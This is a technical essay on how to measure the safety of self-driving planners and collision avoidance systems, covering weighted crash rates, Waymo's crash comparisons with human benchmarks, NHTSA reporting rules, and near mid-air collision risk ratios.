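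The learned planner's results also show how misleading an unweighted rate can be. In the altered traffic, it had 0.046 accidents per test, or one every 5.4 miles. In ordinary simulated traffic, it had one every 1.54 million miles, and the weighted results agreed with this within the precision of the test. Feng and colleagues give the human average on American motorways as one accident per 479,000 miles. By that figure, the planner is about three times as safe as a human, but the unweighted rate would make it look almost 90,000 times as dangerous.

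Even a weighted rate applies only to the traffic the simulator models as ordinary. Feng and colleagues used recordings from dry motorways in daylight, so their result does not cover rain or city streets. Crashes are also too rare in such recordings to show how often people make serious mistakes. Liu and colleagues therefore made each simulated driver sometimes overlook a neighbouring vehicle, and adjusted how often this happened until the types of crash matched real statistics.

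The same group applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), reports about 3,500 test episodes and 936 hours of computing. At this crash rate, 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving would produce about 30 crashes, so the method reduces the testing needed by far less than it would for a planner as safe as a human.

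Most benchmarks of hard scenes cannot be corrected in this way, because their developers picked the scenes without recording how often each kind occurs in traffic. On Bench2Drive, a car meets a dangerous situation every 150 metres, far more often than in real driving, so a collision rate from that benchmark only measures how planners cope with its selection of situations. Liu and colleagues estimate the crash rate and separately test basic skills, using cases chosen to cover different levels of risk. A system passes a skill only if it avoids a collision in every case, and Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14 skills.

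## Crash and near-miss rates in real operation

The crash rate of a vehicle in service measures the whole system. A driverless taxi may crash because its perception misses a cyclist or because its planner brakes too late, and the rate also depends on which streets the operator serves. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has remote staff who give its cars extra information in unusual situations, and its published crash rates pool many software and hardware releases. These rates are therefore weak evidence about any one planner. But they include real injuries, and calculating them involves the same choices of event, denominator and comparison as a benchmark score.

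### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo's Safety Impact page covers 271.3 million miles travelled without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of Waymo cars in a crash per million miles, whoever was at fault, with the same rate for human-driven cars.

| Crash category | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | 95% interval |
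|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −99% to −85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −85% to −79% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −85% to −77% |

The published differences imply 3 Waymo crashes with a serious injury, 183 with any injury and 80 with an airbag deployment. The intervals in the table are exact Poisson intervals for these counts, with the human rate treated as known. The difference is largest but least certain for serious injuries, because it is based on only three crashes. With six such crashes, the difference would have been 90%. In earlier releases, Waymo reported a difference of 92% at 170 million miles and, in Waymo (2026), 94% at 220 million. That rise is too small to show that the cars improved.

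The difference also depends on which vehicles' airbags are counted. Airbag deployments in the Waymo car itself are 95% below the benchmark, compared with 82% for deployments in any vehicle, probably because a driver who hits the back of a Waymo can set off their own airbag without setting off the Waymo's. Deployments in any vehicle are the better measure of harm to everyone on the road.

The reduction in crashes can be smaller for less severe categories. Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, published a peer-reviewed comparison over 7.1 million miles in 2024. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the comparison found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark but 55% fewer police-reported crashes. Their 2025 study covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The latest figures on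 Waymo's page show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections against 404 expected from the benchmark, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes against 169 expected.

### Building the human benchmark

The human rates come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Waymo then adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. If $w_a$ is the share of Waymo's miles in area $a$ and $h_a$ is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

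$$B=\sum_a w_a h_a .$$

Suppose humans have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they drive a quarter of their miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs, they average 3. For a taxi fleet that drives three quarters of its miles downtown, the adjusted benchmark is 5, the rate humans would have with the same mix of miles. If the fleet has 1.5 crashes per million miles, its rate is 50% below the plain human average and 70% below the adjusted benchmark.

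Another adjustment covers crashes that human drivers never report to the police. Waymo cites a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the police-reported injury rate by 0.68. This raises the benchmark from 2.56 to 3.77 and the difference from 74% to 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries. For crashes with only property damage, the page puts the unreported share at 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, which would mean multiplying the police count by 2.5 or by 3.3. Waymo (2025) stopped showing police-reported crashes on the page, saying that California's police records miss many of these minor crashes. The reason is sound, but the change also removed a category in which Waymo's advantage had been smaller. The results can still be downloaded.

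Human and driverless crash rates must also use the same unit, either crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so it should be compared with 3.3. A fleet with a rate of 2.5 would be 24% below that figure, but would look 32% worse than human drivers if compared with 1.9.

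### From a scratch to a police report

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. They used Waymo's mileage, but read the operators' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged for themselves whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. For Waymo's 50 million driverless miles in that period, their counts give three very different results when compared with the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

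| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported by the operator | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| A person would or might report | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| A person would report | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row isn't a fair comparison because it includes Waymo crashes that caused only a scratch, but includes human crashes only if they were reported to police. Teoh and colleagues use the second row, which puts Waymo's crash rate 60% to 75% below the human rate (95% interval). They consider this estimate conservative because it includes the doubtful cases.

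Their own check leaves some doubt about that. Police involvement appears in the records of 16% of the crashes they judged not reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the reportable ones. If these shares hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, the police were involved in about 83 of them, more than the 64 counted. Using 83 would reduce the difference to 59%. Waymo's crash rate would still be much lower, but the exact percentage depends on judgements about the operators' short descriptions.

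The two comparisons also use different benchmarks for San Francisco. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's human injury rate there is 4.56, while that of Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Their rates are close in Phoenix (1.33 in both) and Los Angeles (1.69 for Waymo and 1.73 for Teoh and colleagues). The years differ, but the gap in San Francisco is probably mainly due to the area covered. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mostly within the city. Waymo's weighting fits its service better, provided that the mileage estimates for small areas are accurate.

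Mileage estimates for human drivers can be wrong even for large areas. In Phoenix, the number of human crashes fell slightly between 2023 and 2024, but the crash rate rose from 4.56 to 5.55 because the official mileage dropped by 18%. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in reporting, but found that it did not affect their conclusions.

### What operators must report

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required crash reports from operators of automated vehicles since 2021 under its Standing General Order. An operator has to report a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Until 2025, any physical contact with the vehicle counted as a crash. Human drivers usually have to report a crash only if the damage exceeds a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas.

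NHTSA issued a third amendment to its crash-reporting rules in April 2025, which took effect on 16 June. According to NHTSA's summary, the current rules set a property-damage threshold for reporting less severe crashes of driverless vehicles. Companies must report the most severe crashes within five days and the others monthly, and two companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information.

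The amendment makes the reports more comparable to police data, but less comparable to earlier reports. Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of the earlier crashes too minor for a reasonable person to report. If the new threshold excluded all of these, a fleet's count would fall by 78% without any change in its driving. Driverless cars can also reach a damage threshold more easily than ordinary cars, because a light touch can break an expensive exterior sensor.

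### Why incident counts cannot rank companies

The federal crash reports do not include mileage. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, Waymo had 64 possibly police-reportable crashes in driverless operation, and Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless service in 2023, had 41. Cruise's crash rate would have been lower than Waymo's only if it had driven more than 32 million driverless miles. NHTSA does not require operators to publish their mileage, and companies other than Waymo have released little or none of this data. The comparison would also need to adjust for location, since 78% of Cruise's crashes in the sample were in San Francisco, compared with 39% of Waymo's.

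Companies also file reports differently, which distorts the counts. The 1,692 records that Teoh and colleagues started from described only 977 incidents, partly because Cruise and its owner General Motors both reported the same crashes. Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that a search for "none" in the 2021–2024 data returns 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's, so a reader could wrongly conclude that almost no other company had driverless crashes. NHTSA also warns that companies sometimes classified driver-assistance systems as driverless ones, and vice versa.

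Even tow-away counts are misleading, because operators often tow an automated vehicle that cannot continue driving itself, however slight the damage. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Reversing crashes appear more than ten times as common among driverless crashes as among human ones if any tow is treated as a sign of severity, but none remain if only the other vehicle's tow counts.

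Dividing incident counts by mileage helps only if the incidents and the miles come from the same place. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents from many jurisdictions by miles driven in California alone, a mismatch the paper acknowledges. Its incident count rises slightly over time and its rate per mile falls slightly, but neither trend is statistically significant.

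Jang avoids using mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all operators. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human-driven ones. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, while for human-driven vehicles the two are equally common. These results don't show whether driverless vehicles crash more or less often, because one type's share can fall when other types become more common.

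### Objections to the comparison

Critics point out that driverless cars are often empty, so they have fewer people to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the possibly reportable crashes had nobody inside. Among the more severe crashes in Jang's data, someone was injured in 28% of those involving a driverless vehicle, 44% of those involving a driverless vehicle with passengers, and 66% of those involving a human-driven vehicle. Empty vehicles therefore account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles. Waymo replies that its injury category includes people outside its cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag result is a strong reply because it shows the same 82% difference as the injury result. If every Waymo crash were as likely to cause an injury as one with passengers on board, the injury rate would rise by a factor of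 44/28 and still be about 72% below the benchmark.

The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo argues that this benchmark shows the effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It cites an insurance study over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. Comparison with this benchmark does not establish that Waymo is safer than a careful driver, and Teoh and colleagues say that a lower rate than the human average does not make a deployment "safe".

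The adjustment does not account for time of day. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the official mileage is an annual average. Waymo may drive more at night than people do, since 41% of its possibly reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human ones. If so, the current benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's advantage.

A car that stops unexpectedly can contribute to a crash without being touched. Waymo counts crashes in which someone hits its stopped car, but excludes those in which nothing touched it, even if it may have contributed. This matches police data, which also list only vehicles that were in contact, but neither Waymo's rate nor the human one includes a crash between two other cars swerving around a stationary taxi. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is also least certain for crashes in which its car is hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues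 found a rate 40% below the human one, with an interval from 65% below to 3% above.

Operators also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to determine from them which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them. Independent researchers can check the descriptions against such recorded fields, but they still depend on Waymo for the mileage.

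Waymo's driving record is still too short to support firm conclusions about deaths. At the human rate in the study by Teoh and colleagues, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crash involvements, so Waymo could show a significantly lower rate only if it had at most one. The company does not yet report fatal crashes as a separate category.

### Near mid-air collisions

Aircraft collide too rarely for analysts to measure a system's safety directly from collisions, so they count close approaches instead. In simulation studies, a near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are simultaneously less than 500 feet (152 metres) apart horizontally and less than 100 feet (30 metres) apart vertically. For pilot reports, the US Federal Aviation Administration uses a looser definition, which requires either a distance of less than 500 feet or a pilot's statement that there was a danger of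 collision. Two aircraft 300 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet apart vertically are 361 feet from each other, so they meet the reporting definition but not the simulation one. Counts based on the two definitions are therefore not comparable.

Loss of separation is a much earlier warning. Air traffic controllers typically keep en route aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Separation is lost only if both distances are below these minimums. Two aircraft 3 nautical miles and 800 feet apart have lost separation but are still far outside the cylinder.

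To judge a collision avoidance system, analysts simulate the same encounters with and without it and compute the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio}=\frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision with the system})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision without the system})} .$$

A ratio of 0.1 means that the system removes 90% of the risk. The remaining risk consists of near collisions that the system failed to prevent and "induced" ones, in which the aircraft would have passed safely if the system had not steered one into the other's path.

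Suppose an analyst simulates 100,000 encounters. Without a system, 3,000 lose separation and 1,000 of these become near mid-air collisions. Systems A and B both alert in all 3,000 cases, but B also alerts in far more of the 97,000 harmless encounters.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Near collisions not prevented | 80 | 60 |
| Near collisions induced | 20 | 10 |
| Risk ratio | 0.10 | 0.07 |
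| Encounters with an alert | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Unnecessary alerts | 1,000 | 17,000 |

B has the lower risk ratio, but 85% of its alerts are unnecessary, compared with 25% of A's. Pilots who receive many false alerts may start to ignore them. If they ignore 5% of A's alerts and 20% of B's, regardless of the danger, the risk ratios in use are

$$\text{A: }0.95\times0.10+0.05=0.145,\qquad \text{B: }0.80\times0.07+0.20=0.256 .$$

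Evaluations of TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, and of its successor ACAS X report both alert rates and the risk ratio. They also count reversals, such as an instruction to climb followed by one to descend. A drone that avoids traffic automatically has no pilot who might ignore an alert, but each unnecessary manoeuvre uses energy and may bring the drone closer to a third aircraft.

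### A risk ratio for planner benchmarks

Planner benchmarks could report the same set of numbers if they had a baseline for the "without the system" case, such as the constant-speed planner that NAVSIM uses to filter out easy scenes. Suppose this baseline collides in 200 of 1,000 scenes, and planners P and Q each collide in 20.

| | Planner P | Planner Q |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in the 200 scenes where the baseline collides | 15 | 5 |
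| Collisions in the other 800 scenes | 5 | 15 |
| Collision rate | 2% | 2% |
| Risk ratio | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Hard braking in the other 800 scenes | 4% | 25% |

P and Q have the same number of collisions per run, but Q has fewer than P in dangerous scenes and three times as many in scenes that started out harmless. Since most ordinary driving is harmless, P would probably have fewer collisions on the road. Q's frequent hard braking would also bother passengers and increase the risk of being hit from behind, and at-fault collision rates leave out those collisions. Counting unnecessary braking would reveal this problem even if no simulated car hit Q.

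The ratio also partly accounts for how hard a test is. A collision rate of 4% is good if the baseline collides in 40% of the scenes but poor if it collides in 5%. But the ratio depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline braked for anything in its path and collided in only 50 of the 1,000 scenes, the risk ratio of both planners would be 0.40 instead of 0.10.

A risk ratio does not account for how often dangerous encounters occur. If a drone's avoidance system has a risk ratio of 0.1 but the drone meets 20 times as many aircraft as an unprotected drone, in otherwise similar encounters, it will have twice as many near collisions. An operator therefore needs both the ratio from simulation and the encounter rate, per flight hour or per mile, on the routes it serves.
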